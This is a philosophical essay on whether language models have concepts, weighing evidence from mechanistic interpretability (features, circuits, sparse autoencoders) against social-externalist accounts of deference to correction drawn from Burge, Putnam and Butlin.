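# When does a language model have a concept? Internal computation and deference to correction as criteria

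## Concepts, language models and the two criteria

Concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. Anyone who thinks that snow melts uses a concept of snow and a concept of melting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent sentences about snow, arthritis and arithmetic. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would show that a model has the concepts its sentences seem to express. Some look at the computation inside the model. Others look at whether the model accepts correction from people who understand a word better, as human speakers do with words they only half understand.

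Whether a model has a concept matters in practice to the people who use it. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an unusual diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that she cannot decide how far to trust the diagnosis without some view of what the model has understood about the disease. The model's score on medical benchmarks is not enough, because a model can score well by using shortcuts, and because she would already have to know what is wrong with the patient to know which past cases resemble this one.

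Whether a model's words mean anything may also depend on whether it has concepts. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) note that when a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, depending on which concept she meant to express. They argue that a language model has neither the concepts nor the intentions, so when it produces the sentence, "bat" means neither the animal nor the equipment. Belief also requires concepts. Nobody can believe that arthritis is painful, for example, without a concept of arthritis. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey these disputes and trace much of the disagreement to researchers' often unstated assumptions about meaning, representation and belief.

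### Having a concept and knowing about its object

Having a concept of a thing, kind, property or operation means being able to think about it as such. A patient can think of her sore knee as a nuisance without having the concept of arthritis, but she needs that concept to think of it as arthritis.

Having a concept doesn't require knowing much about what it refers to. Someone who knows only that viruses are tiny and make people ill can still wonder whether a virus gave her a cold, and she is wondering about the same kind of thing that a virologist studies. Philosophers call what a concept refers to its *content*. A thinker's *conception* is the body of beliefs and examples she connects with the concept. This person's conception of viruses contains far less than the virologist's, and she might add a false belief to it, such as that antibiotics kill viruses. That belief is false only because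 it is about viruses. If her poor conception gave her concept a different content, she and the virologist would be talking about different things, and he would have no mistake to correct. Philosophers disagree about how poor a conception can be before the thinker no longer has the concept.

Her two beliefs fit bacteria just as well, so they can't explain why her concept is a concept of viruses. One explanation is social externalism, the thesis that the content of a person's concepts depends partly on how others in the community use the associated words. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed it in the 1970s with examples of speakers who only partly understand words such as "elm" and "arthritis". It applies to *lexical concepts*, which a thinker associates with words of a public language.

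A further requirement, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed and called the generality constraint, is that concepts must recombine. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the soup is cold and that the dog is old can also think that the dog is cold and that the soup is old. A thermostat responds to cold, but it can't combine cold with anything except the room it is in, so by this test it has no concept of cold.

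Whether language models meet the constraint is partly an empirical question, and the closest evidence is about sentences. Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the type of network behind most current models, did almost perfectly on artificial tests that put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it had not appeared before. The transformers failed almost completely on structures more deeply nested than any in training. Researchers later traced some of that failure to quirks of the benchmark, and removing the quirks raised scores significantly.

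### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next,

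P(next token | all the tokens so far).

Training sets the weights. In *pretraining*, the network receives text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and predicts each token from those before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Posttraining* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its own responses, so that it favours the kind people preferred. Many recent models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

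This doesn't show how a trained model arrives at its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". A network could lower its prediction error on sums by storing thousands of them or by learning to add, and researchers have to examine its internal computation to tell which it did.

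### Features, circuits and interventions

For each input, every unit in the network takes on a value called its *activation*. Activations change with every token, while the weights are fixed after training. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or a point *x* in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A *feature* is a direction *w* in that space that corresponds to some property of the input or task, and the product *w*·*x* measures how strongly the feature is present. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge.

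Features are hard to find because a layer appears to hold many more of them than it has units, with their directions slightly overlapping, so that a single unit takes part in dozens of features. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that has to reconstruct the layer's activations from only a few active elements at a time. They still debate how faithfully these elements match the features the model uses.

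Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to track that the subject is plural. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read singular or plural off the activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the information is there, but the model might not use it to choose the verb. Researchers can test whether it does with a *causal intervention*, in which they change an internal state and observe the output. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number, and the model's verbs agreed with their subjects less well, so the model had been relying on that information. An intervention can also strengthen a feature. When researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a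 question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of which internal states and steps of a network produce its behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One of the simplest circuits completes repeated sequences. For example, if a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, the circuit supplies "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. It needs two attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An early head tags each token with the token just before it, so "Jordan" is tagged as coming after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a later head finds the token with that tag and copies it forward. The circuit works equally well on strings of random tokens, which shows that it carries out a general procedure and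 doesn't depend on a stored fact about Michael Jordan.

### What counts as correction

The word "correction" is used for several things in this debate, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. Suppose a model calls spiders insects.

Its developers might correct it in training, by marking that answer down or by using text that contains the word used properly. Neither requires telling the model in words that it made a mistake. Both change the model's weights, and the change carries over into every later conversation.

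A user might correct the model in conversation by typing that spiders are arachnids. This doesn't change the weights. The remark becomes part of the text the model is processing, so it changes the activations and may change the answers that follow. A new conversation starts without the remark unless the surrounding software has saved it and supplies it again.

A speaker can also have a standing disposition to change her use of a word if corrected. Someone who calls spiders insects may be ready to stop as soon as a biologist corrects her, and she can have this disposition even if she never meets a biologist. A model could likewise have it without ever being corrected, or lack it despite many corrections in conversation.

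The distinction matters because some accounts of deference require much less than a disposition. An earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), sets out the idea that models defer just by adjusting their use of words to fit human usage in their training data. The survey also calls for experiments on the separate question of whether models can interact deferentially with human speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a still weaker notion, which they find in the work of Mandelkern and Linzen and call *weak deference*, on which a speaker's word has its conventional meaning if she picked it up from a community that uses it with that meaning. Weak deference depends only on the word's history, so a model that learned "insect" from English text would qualify even if nothing anyone said could change how it used the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye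 reject weak deference as insufficient because they think that borrowing a meaning also requires an intention.

### Two criteria and two imagined models

A model meets the *internal-computation criterion* for a concept if the right kind of representation or procedure inside it produces its behaviour. Information that the model contains but doesn't use doesn't count, which is why interventions matter so much to this view. The right kind of representation or procedure has to be specified for each concept. For addition, it would be a procedure that yields the sum of any two numbers within the model's range, including pairs that weren't in training. For arthritis, it might be a feature that responds to the disease under many descriptions and shapes what the model writes about it.

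A model has a concept under the *deference criterion* if it is disposed to adjust its use of the associated word to match that of competent speakers or experts. This criterion applies only to lexical concepts. The model must change how it applies the word, so a model that repeats "spiders are arachnids" and then lists a tarantula among the insects has not adjusted.

Strictly, each criterion is a sufficient condition, so a model that fails one might still have the concept by the other. The two conflict when their defenders also treat them as necessary and conclude that a model lacks the concept if it fails their test.

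An imagined pair of models brings the conflict out. The first, the stubborn adder, has a general procedure for addition and gets every sum right. It also calls the result of a multiplication a "sum", and nothing that anyone tells it changes this. The other, the pliable reciter, has no such procedure. It pieces its answers together from memorised fragments of worked examples and often goes wrong on a pair of numbers that the fragments don't cover, but whenever someone corrects an answer or its use of "sum", it falls into line. Suppose too that everyone who corrects them knows what the word means, so that the reciter never has the chance to accept a bad correction. With both criteria read as necessary as well as sufficient, the verdicts on the concept of addition are these:

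| Imagined model | Internal-computation criterion | Deference criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn adder: general procedure, ignores every correction | Has the concept | Lacks the concept |
| Pliable reciter: memorised fragments, accepts every correction | Lacks the concept | Has the concept |

Someone who judges by internal computation will say that the reciter resembles Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of possible exchanges. On this view, correcting the reciter only adds to its table. A defender of deference will compare the reciter with the woman who knows two things about viruses. The reciter has only a partial conception of addition, but it means by "sum" what everyone else means. The defender will also say that the adder's "sum" doesn't have the meaning of the English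 word, however good the adder's arithmetic is.

Using addition as the example slightly favours the internal computation criterion, because a procedure can carry out addition and researchers can look for that procedure inside the model. No known procedure corresponds to arthritis in the same way, and we are much more inclined to go by what doctors mean by that word.

Nanda and colleagues trained something close to the adder, a small transformer that does addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 comes to 13. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. Later in the same training run, after about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent, and the researchers found that it was now using a compact general circuit. The network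 handles only modular sums, so it cannot be corrected in conversation.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that, given a suitable format, learned to represent the carried digit explicitly when multiplying. It contrasts this network with large pretrained models, which seemed in studies from 2024 and 2025 to rely on rules of thumb that each work for a limited range of numbers. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers have not agreed on whether models reason abstractly or rely more on memorisation and heuristics, and they probably do a mixture of both. Queloz and Beckmann think such a mixture is normal in these systems. In their view, several mechanisms of uneven quality work on the same answer at once, and the others can override a sound one. They would therefore credit a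 model with understanding only where it reliably uses the sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. A model that contains a good circuit for addition but answers some sums without using it might not meet that standard.

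## The case for judging by internal computation

The pliable reciter resembles Blockhead, an example from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that still gives good reason to think it matters how a system produces its answers. Block was arguing against an idea that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A simple program can fool a gullible judge, so Block first strengthened the idea. In his version, a machine is intelligent, meaning that it has any thought or reason at all, if it can give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. He then described Blockhead, a machine that can do this but has no intelligence.

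### Block's machine

Anyone typing for an hour can produce only finitely many strings of sentences. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When someone types sentence A, a machine picks at random a listed string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence.

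This machine, in Block's words, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The man looks like a genius until we learn his method and realize that his brilliant moves aren't evidence of how well he plays.

The machine would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that storing one reply for each possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take 10^400 entries. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Language models are almost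 certainly not tables of this kind. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that their results on behavioural tests make the lookup-table view highly implausible, although the tests don't prove that models use representations.

The example also applies to concepts and correction. Some of the strings on the tape will be conversations in which Aunt Bertha says she has arthritis in her thigh, is told that arthritis affects only joints, and uses the word properly from then on. Within a single conversation, the machine accepts correction as well as she would. If deference depended only on what a system says after a correction, the machine would have the concept of arthritis, which is hard to believe.

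Behaviour can still be evidence of what happens inside. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests on these grounds, while granting that Block's machine could pass some of them. One such test is the false-belief task, which asks where a character will look for something that was moved while she was away. In 2023, Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well on such stories as nine-year-old children. When Ullman changed the stories slightly without changing the required inference, performance fell significantly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* concludes that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people solve it that may not hold for a model.

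Block's argument shows that one way of producing sensible talk isn't intelligent, but not which ways are. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians just because their minds worked differently from ours. He suggested that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, and wished he could say more about what that was. The argument also concerns intelligence in general, so it doesn't establish what a system needs in order to have the concept of arthritis.

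### Concepts as roles in thought

Conceptual-role theories are meant to fill this gap. On these theories, a state's role in the thinker's inferences and, in some versions, in perception and action determines which concept it is. For example, someone who has the concept *and* can infer "it is raining" from "it is cold and it is raining", and can put the two halves back together. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give another example, comparative words such as "larger", which we use to work out how things compare.

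Block's machine has no state with such a role. Aunt Bertha's complaint about her arthritis and her question about treatments for it are on different stretches of tape, and neither affects the other. In a language model, one internal state can affect many answers. Words that occur in similar contexts also have vectors that lie close together, and some of these relations plausibly reflect inferential roles, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note.

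Beckmann and Queloz explain how a network could store such a role. Suppose a model reads "Golden Gate" and then "Bridge". An attention head copies information from the earlier words to the position of "Bridge". The next layer, a multilayer perceptron, combines this with the information already there, which makes the Golden Gate Bridge feature more active. It also adds features that the model has learned to connect with the bridge. In the simplest case, with one unit for each feature, a single large weight between the bridge unit and the "in San Francisco" unit would store the bridge's location. Real models spread features over many units, but the principle is the same.

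It is hard to say which connections make the concept what it is. If all of them did, the woman who believes that antibiotics kill viruses would have a different concept from the virologist's, and he could not correct her. So a conceptual-role theorist may count only a few, such as the connection between being a bachelor and being unmarried. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish connections that help define a concept from those that record facts about the world, but they set aside the old dispute about how sharp the distinction is. Examining the network may not help much, since on their account the same layers store both kinds. Researchers could map every connection of a model's virus feature and still disagree about which ones the concept needs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object more generally to conceptual roles.

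### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz base their framework on the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts or appearances are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. In *conceptual understanding*, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear, such as under different names, in different languages or in pictures, and represents them all with one feature. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects features with one another, for instance to represent Marie Curie as a physicist, and keeps track of things that change. In *principled understanding*, it replaces a store of separate cases with a compact procedure that covers them all, as the small network that learned modular addition did.

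Having a concept of a bridge or a disease requires only the first tier, but some of the clearest evidence that a network uses what it represents comes from the second, in research on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a line of one player's discs is trapped between two of the opponent's, the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

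The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network, and recovered the state of the squares with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler code. The network represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and each label corresponded to a direction in the network's activity.

Since a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information, both teams also altered discs in the network's internal representation of the board. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, which shows that it was using the representation to choose its moves.

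### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a concept inside a commercial chatbot dates from May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized model. Earlier work had used much smaller models. The autoencoder approximates the activations *x* of the model's middle layer as a sum of feature directions,

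x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where each *dᵢ* is a direction, *fᵢ(x)* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, the second penalises too much feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One of its features was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic's public announcement *Golden Gate Claude* called "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz are more careful, and look for several kinds of evidence before comparing the feature with a human concept.

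A concept of the bridge should be active whenever the bridge comes up, however it is described, a property researchers call *sensitivity*. The feature responded to photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature activates reliably, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Templeton and colleagues called this a basic check, said they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously, and didn't report how often the feature fails to activate for more indirect descriptions.

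The feature also has to be *specific*. If it responded equally to every famous landmark, it would represent landmarks in general. To test this, the researchers had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand passages that activated the feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The passages that activated it strongly all matched well. Weaker activations also occurred on passages about similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

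*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Naming a feature after its strongest examples can therefore mislead. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does. Weak activity might also be harmless, depending on what the rest of the model does with it. A visitor to another San Francisco landmark, for example, may be reminded of the bridge without confusing the two.

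The next thing to test is therefore causal effect. In a famous result, Claude claimed to be the bridge when researchers turned the feature up. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the model uses the feature to produce its output. They draw on Yetman and Williams, who hold that a representation must both help cause the relevant behaviour and explain why that behaviour succeeds.

I think the experiment supports the first requirement much better than the second.

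The experiment shows that later layers use the direction to represent the bridge. But it set the feature far outside its normal range, and Claude made a mistake as a result. To test whether the feature explains Claude's correct answers about the bridge, researchers would want to suppress it and see whether those answers became wrong.

Templeton and colleagues did something similar with a feature for errors in computer code. It responded to misspelt variable names in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in English prose. When they forced the feature to a high value, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. The feature's normal activity evidently helped Claude predict the error.

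The researchers found a similar feature for functions that add numbers. It was active even for a function that added only by calling another function. When they forced it to be active while Claude read a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. So the same internal state affected both the answer and the explanation, as one would hope of a concept of addition. But the researchers chose their main examples partly for being easy to interpret, so these successes don't show how well a typical feature would do.

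More recent work has compared features with concepts that researchers define in advance. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses simple ones, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence. For each concept, it measures how likely a feature is to be more active on an example that contains the concept than on one that doesn't. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored lower than features from one trained with the correct labels. This is unsurprising, since the ordinary autoencoder was trained without labels, but it means that a feature may match a human concept only roughly, even when the concept is very simple. A poor match could also result from a flaw in the autoencoder rather than in the model, and the same doubt applies to all the tests above.

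In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from existing theories of mental representation and argue that language models satisfy each one. These include carrying information about the world, affecting behaviour and having a structure that mirrors the thing represented. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act.

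### How a feature can be wrong

Someone who has a concept can misapply it, as when a walker who has the concept of a sheep mistakes a distant rock for one. This is a problem for the view that a feature's content is whatever activates it. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature becomes strongly active for a picture of a different red bridge in fog. We would like to call that a mistake, but on this view the feature stands for "the Golden Gate Bridge or a similar bridge in fog", so the activation is not a mistake.

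One solution appeals to functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because that is why evolution preserved hearts. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function, and a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain representation in a similar way. If an internal state has the function of indicating sheep, it is in error when a rock activates it, however often that happens.

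Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models. According to the summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they require an internal state to carry information about something in the world through suitable causal relations, and to have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Training can provide this history because it keeps changes that improve the model's output. People who have seen the bridge write about it, and their text carries information about it to the model, so the model doesn't need a camera or a body.

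On this account, the standard of correctness comes from the model's past. A feature can therefore be wrong even if no one corrects it and the model would ignore a correction. The stubborn adder's defenders need this standard, because without it they could not say what the adder's internal states are supposed to do.

It is less clear that training gives a feature the right function. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the bridge feature's function might be to indicate the bridge, or only to indicate that words such as "suspension" are likely to follow. The two nearly always go together in text. Beckmann and Queloz themselves stress that a model learns a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is strongest for models that developers have also trained on human feedback. This is plausible, because a rater who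 knows where the bridge is will mark down an answer that puts it in Los Angeles, however natural the sentence sounds, so the facts about the bridge affect which internal states training preserves.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the claim that models have concepts. They argue that internal states can be about things in the world, but explicitly leave open whether models understand anything or have mental properties. Beckmann and Queloz go further when they compare the bridge feature with a human concept. They also mention a rival explanation of error, which requires only that other people can judge whether a use is right. Models plausibly meet that condition too, but it puts the standard outside the model, which gives up part of what made the internal view distinctive.

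### Shea's case for a deep difference

Looking inside models can also count against the claim that they have concepts. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that chatbots lack a kind of thinking that is central to how people use concepts. He was replying to Sarah Fisher, who had raised the question of concepts in language models.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a sofa will go up a narrow staircase. Her concepts of a sofa and a staircase can combine with almost any of her other concepts, as the generality constraint requires. They also give her access to more specialised systems, such as those for vision, movement and navigation. She can picture the sofa at the turn of the stairs and imagine tilting it. Shea calls this connection between general concepts and specialised systems "plug-and-play". In his view, the results come together in a "global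 playground", where the thinker builds one representation of the whole situation. She also has to direct her attention, suppress distractions and check how her thinking is going.

Shea thinks that this hybrid form of thought helps people with the frame problem, which is working out which of the many things they know are relevant to the matter in hand. He argues that chatbots based on language models don't think this way, because they lack many of the specialised systems and may lack anything like the playground. A chatbot might still give the right answer about the sofa by drawing on what people have written about sofas and stairs, and the conversation would then not reveal the difference that interests Shea.

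He is cautious about how far this goes. A model that has learned which colours resemble which might already have a specialised representation of colour, in which it could run simulations. Developers can add images, video and robotic controls. He says the playground could be close or far beyond any system now in prospect.

He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition, so he doesn't conclude that chatbots have no concepts either. Young children, computers and perhaps some animals can have concepts if concepts only need to combine freely, but current chatbots don't qualify if concepts require everything in his account of human thought. His view applies the internal-computation criterion but also reveals a problem with it. Two researchers could agree about everything inside a model and still disagree about whether it has concepts, because they disagree about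 how much the right kind of computation has to include.

### Several mechanisms for one ability

The criterion is easiest to apply when one mechanism produces one ability. Language models rarely work this way, and Beckmann and Queloz describe them as containing a "motley mix" of mechanisms.

When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at least two pathways contribute. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes several sports more likely, including football. The other responds to Michael Jordan's name, makes basketball much more likely and suppresses the alternatives. Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but it also has rules that apply only after a move to one particular square, and units that track how far the game has gone. Near the end of a game it seems to rely less on this representation, perhaps because cruder methods are good enough.

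Mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, whatever the argument is about. Yet the same model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. For example, "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" together imply that some apples are institutions, but other mechanisms respond to how strange this sounds and can override the logical circuit.

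Merullo and colleagues have shown that a model's crude parts can be separated to some extent from its general ones. They sorted a model's components by how much small changes to them would increase its errors across many inputs. Removing the components that mattered for only a few inputs made the model worse at reciting its training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact. So a model can contain both something like Block's table and something much more general.

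Queloz and Beckmann credit a model with a concept only if the sound one among these mechanisms, such as the circuit for logical form, reliably controls its answer. Merely containing that circuit is not enough, because the circuit might have little influence on a given answer, and it would be odd to say the model used the concept when the rest of the network determined the answer. But under this requirement, a model may have a concept when it answers one question and seem to lack it when the question is worded differently.

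Alternatively, the concept could be the whole collection of mechanisms, which is closer to how we treat people. A doctor may recognise arthritis from a patient's hands, from a scan or from her memory of similar cases, and we don't ask which of these methods is her concept. But Block's table is also a collection of mechanisms, each of which handles a single conversation. If any collection that gives the right answers counts as a concept, the table has concepts after all.

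In some cases, a better answer is that the concept is a state the different mechanisms share. A photograph, a Greek sentence and an English name all activate the same bridge feature by different routes, and this is no objection to calling the feature a concept. Beckmann and Queloz think the purpose of concepts is to connect many routes to one thing. The answer fails where the mechanisms share no state, or where two mechanisms produce conflicting results and the stronger one determines the output.

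People use shortcuts too, and their shortcuts also conflict. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice the conflict, override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that covers all the cases. If the scan and the look of the hands suggest different diagnoses, the doctor concludes that at least one of them is wrong about the patient's disease. She judges both methods by whether they identify the disease correctly, and is prepared to change her mind about either.

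## The case for judging by deference to correction

Most patients know that arthritis is a painful disease, but they need a doctor to tell them whether they have it. They can still dread it or wonder whether it runs in the family. If having the concept of arthritis required being able to tell it reliably from other diseases, few people outside medicine would have the concept. Defenders of the deference criterion say that these patients have the concept because they are ready to let people who know better correct their use of the word.

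### Burge's arthritis argument

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a patient who is rational, speaks good English and has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. But he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

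The patient's reaction makes sense only if he and the doctor were talking about the same disease. If he had meant "arthritis or something like it in the thigh", his belief would have been true, and he could have replied that he was using the word differently. Instead he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis, so he must have had the concept of arthritis while he was mistaken.

Burge then imagines the same patient in a different community. His body, pains and history are unchanged. He hears the same words at the same times and is just as inclined to say "I have arthritis in the thigh". But doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints.

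Burge argues that the patient in this second community has no beliefs about arthritis. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, nor do any of his other words, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says he has arthritis in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

So the patient's thoughts differ between the two communities, although everything inside him is the same. The difference must come from how other people use the word, as social externalists hold. His readiness to accept correction is also the same in both communities. That readiness ties him to his community's usage, which gives his concept its content.

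To meet the deference criterion, the patient only has to be ready to accept correction, even if the doctor never corrects him. Burge remarks that the patient could have died as soon as he voiced his fear, and his thoughts would still have been about arthritis.

Burge wrote about people, but his reasoning also applies to neural networks if they have concepts at all. Two networks with the same weights, processing the same text, could have different concepts because the communities around them used a word differently, and examining their circuits would not reveal the difference. Some defenders of the internal view have conceded something similar. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, let a state's function depend on how training selected it, which the finished weights don't record either.

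In *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*, Silva Filho quotes Burge's later account of how he came to the argument. Burge had noticed that he used many words without fully understanding them, and he came to see this as part of the human condition, at least in complex societies.

The argument falls short of a proof, since, as Sawyer (2003) grants while defending it in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, one could consistently say that the patient has a private concept of his own. But one would then have to reinterpret much ordinary talk about what people believe. Sawyer also answers an objection from Åsa Maria Wikforss, who suggests that the patient's mistake might be medical and not a misuse of the word. The second community could be our own in the future, after doctors discover that arthritis also affects the ligaments. The two communities would then have different theories of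 one disease, and the patient would have the same concept in both.

Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, and that such cases surely sometimes occur. That seems enough to save the thought experiment, but we can't settle real cases by stipulation. If a model disputes a doctor's definition, we may not know whether it is misusing a word or disagreeing about a disease.

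### Elms, gold and water

Burge was building on Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), in which Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. He associates the same ideas with both words, roughly those of a common tree that sheds its leaves. Even so, he refers to elms when he says "elm" and to beeches when he says "beech", and nothing in his head explains the difference.

Putnam explains this by what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", but only those few need to know how to test for it, because the others can consult them when in doubt. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone.

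He doesn't think every word works like this. "Chair", for instance, needs no experts. "Sum" is probably closer to "chair" than to "gold", since most adults can add. This may be another reason deference seems less relevant to addition than to arthritis.

Putnam's most famous example supports a different point, that a speaker's thoughts don't determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a complicated chemical formula, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts. But the Earth man's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, although scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover this.

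The difference comes from the liquid that each community had been calling "water". Deference to experts can't explain it, because nobody in 1750 knew enough chemistry to correct either man. Putnam concludes that both society and the physical world help determine what a word refers to. A model that has only dealt with text has had no contact with lakes or rivers. If deference gives its word "water" a reference, it does so through people who have seen and drunk water.

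### Butlin's two stages

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) use externalist ideas like these to explain how people and AI systems could understand each other. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) gives the most explicit test for deference in a machine. He asks whether a medical chatbot that has no skin and has never seen any could understand a user who types "I have a rash".

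Before the question of deference arises, the chatbot must be able to represent things such as skin and rashes. Butlin thinks that what a system's parts represent depends on what the whole system is for. A medical chatbot is for diagnosing its users and recommending what to do. By far the most likely way for it to do this is to combine medical knowledge with a record of each user, which might include a red patch on the calf and a home in the tropics. An accurate record tends to lead to good advice, so the parts that make up the record have the function of representing the user's body and circumstances.

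The chatbot must also be able to recombine what it represents, as Evans's generality constraint requires. It has to represent swelling in an ankle and on an abdomen, and apply the same knowledge about swelling to both. Butlin adds a stronger requirement from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, that a thinker should be able to form new combinations without encountering them first. If a user mentioned a rash, a good chatbot would do this by forming the hypothesis that the user had shingles and choosing questions to test it.

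A system that does all this has concepts, but they might differ from ours. Its nearest equivalent to our concept of a rash might cover bruises too. Butlin uses social externalism to explain how the system could come to share the public concept. His test for deference is whether the system is disposed to change its use of the concept to track expert usage. If it learns that experts don't count certain things as rashes, it must be disposed to stop representing those things as rashes.

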